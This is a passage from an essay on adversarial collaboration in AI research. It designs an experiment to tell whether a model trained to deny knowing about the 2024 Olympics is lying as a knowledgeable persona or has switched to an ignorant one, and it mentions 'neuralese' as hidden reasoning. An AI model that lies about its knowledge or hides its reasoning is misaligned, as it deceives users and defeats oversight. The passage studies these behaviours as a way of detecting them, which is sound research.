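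Chandramouli and colleagues tested the system on three theories of how people sort things into categories. In the first, people compare a new item with examples they remember. In the second, they use a simple rule and memorise the exceptions. In the third, they group similar items into clusters and add new clusters as needed. The researchers generated artificial data from one theory at a time and checked whether the system could identify which theory had produced the data. They also added noise by replacing up to 40% of the answers with random ones.

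Without noise, the system always found the right theory. It identified the theory of remembered examples at every noise level and the cluster theory at all but the highest. It failed to identify the theory of rules and exceptions once more than 10% of the answers were random. Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that the language model writing the computer models tended to produce ones that resembled the other two theories. If so, a theory could lose because its advocate is bad at turning it into a computer model.

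This test used artificial data in which one of the three theories was always true. O'Donohue and Buchanan worried about the harder case, in which none of the candidate theories is true. Opponents can also revise auxiliary claims after seeing the results, which human collaborators try to limit by writing down their interpretations beforehand. The method for choosing experiments is probably the most useful part for research on language models, since an arbiter could use it to compare designs that human opponents have proposed.

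### A design for the 2024 Olympics

Marks and colleagues' example of a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics would suit such a collaboration. The model might play Alice, a character who knows about events up to 2025, and have her lie, or it might switch to Bob, a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. Both would deny knowing about the Games, so an experimenter would have to ask about other events from 2021 to 2025 to tell which character the model is playing.

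The user should ask who won the 2022 football World Cup in the same message as the question about the Games. Alice would deny knowing about the Games but name Argentina as the winner of the World Cup, while Bob wouldn't know about either. If the user asked about the World Cup in a new conversation, both accounts would predict a correct answer, because nothing would have triggered the switch to Bob.

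| Question | If Alice is lying | If the model switches to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 World Cup, in a new conversation | Correct | Correct |
| 2022 World Cup, together with the 2024 Olympics | Correct | Doesn't know |
| 2018 World Cup, together with the 2024 Olympics | Correct | Correct |
| Who won events at the 2024 Olympics, put to other characters in stories | Some of them know | Some of them know |

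Two results would count against both accounts. The first is that the model fails on the 2018 World Cup, which Alice and Bob both know about. The question about the Olympics would then seem to make the model evasive or confused in general. The second is that no character in any story can say who won at the 2024 Olympics, although the model knew before the training and can still answer questions about other events. Both accounts assume that the network has kept this knowledge. If training had erased it, neither a lie nor a switch would be needed to explain the model's failure.

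The result might also be mixed. Suppose Alice correctly answers 90% of questions about 2021 to 2025 and Bob gets 10% right by guessing. If the model switches to Bob in a proportion $s$ of conversations, the average score after a question about the Olympics should be

$$0.9 - 0.8s.$$

A score of 50% would suggest a switch in half of the conversations. But Alice might instead have become reluctant to discuss recent events and be answering only half of the questions. As Newell warned, the average can't distinguish these possibilities, but asking ten questions per conversation could. Most conversations would have about nine correct answers or about one if there were a switch, and around five if Alice were reluctant.

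If the assumptions hold, very little data would be needed. Nine correct answers out of ten would be about 43 million times more likely from Alice than from Bob. Nearly all the remaining doubt is therefore about the assumptions, and asking thousands more questions wouldn't help much. The two sides would do better to spend their time checking three things:

- **Whether Bob exists.** Before training, the experimenter should instruct the model to play someone whose knowledge stops in 2020. If this character still knows who won the 2022 World Cup, the switching account doesn't predict the ignorance that the test looks for.
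- **How long a switch lasts.** A model might return to Alice as soon as it has dealt with the Olympics. The experimenter could place the World Cup question between two questions about the Games and ask for a single short reply. If defenders of the switching account think that Bob could come and go within a sentence, they should say so beforehand, because then this test can't separate the accounts.
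- **Whether the test can detect the difference.** The experimenter should make one copy of the model that has instructions to lie as Alice and another that has instructions to answer as Bob. If the test can't distinguish these copies, it can't identify what training did to the third.

As a separate check, the camps could measure how often each model lies about unrelated matters. If Marks and colleagues are right that training a model to tell one lie makes it more willing to lie in general, a model that had learned to lie as Alice should lie more about those matters than a copy trained to say that it can't discuss the Games. A model that had learned to switch to Bob should not lie more, because Bob is telling the truth as he knows it. If the answers about the World Cup pointed to Alice but the model did not lie more about other subjects, either the character had not changed as expected or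 the denial was just a fixed reply to one topic.

The outcome would tell developers whether to look for signs of dishonesty in the model's activations or to study whatever chooses the characters.

### Loose accounts and closed models

Some accounts of language models are too vague for their defenders to commit to a prediction. Marks and colleagues give an example from their own account, the persona selection model. Developers worry that models may come to reason in "neuralese", a private language that people can't read. The persona selection model implies that reasoning should stay readable if the network treats it as the Assistant's thoughts, but it has no such implication if the network treats it as a calculation behind the scenes. Marks and colleagues don't know which is right, so they say it is unclear whether their account makes a prediction. Many entries in the comparison of rival explanations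 of emergent misalignment were "silent" for a similar reason.

An arbiter could penalize vagueness by having each side give probabilities for the possible results and scoring them. Under a common rule, a forecaster loses $-\log_2 p$ points, where $p$ is the probability she gave to what happened. A forecaster who won't commit herself can give 50% to each of two outcomes and lose one point every time. One who gives 80% to her preferred outcome loses 0.32 points when she is right and 2.32 when she is wrong. If she is right in eight experiments out of ten, she loses about 7.2 points, while the uncommitted forecaster loses 10. A theorist with a vague account could still take part, but her score would reflect how little it helped her predict the results.

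Closed models create a different problem, because outsiders can't inspect the activations of a model like Claude or save copies of it during training. Anthropic can, and Marks and colleagues work there, so one side would control the data that Mellers and colleagues wanted the arbiter to hold. The arbiter could write the test questions and keep them secret until Anthropic had finished training, but would still have to trust the company's account of how it trained the model.

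The Olympics test would be easier to run on an open-weight model, because both camps and the arbiter could have identical copies. The model would also still be available for a follow-up. The consciousness researchers published their protocol in February 2023 and their results in April 2025, and many companies would have withdrawn a model in that time. The losing side could object that larger commercial models behave differently, so the camps should agree beforehand on which models count.
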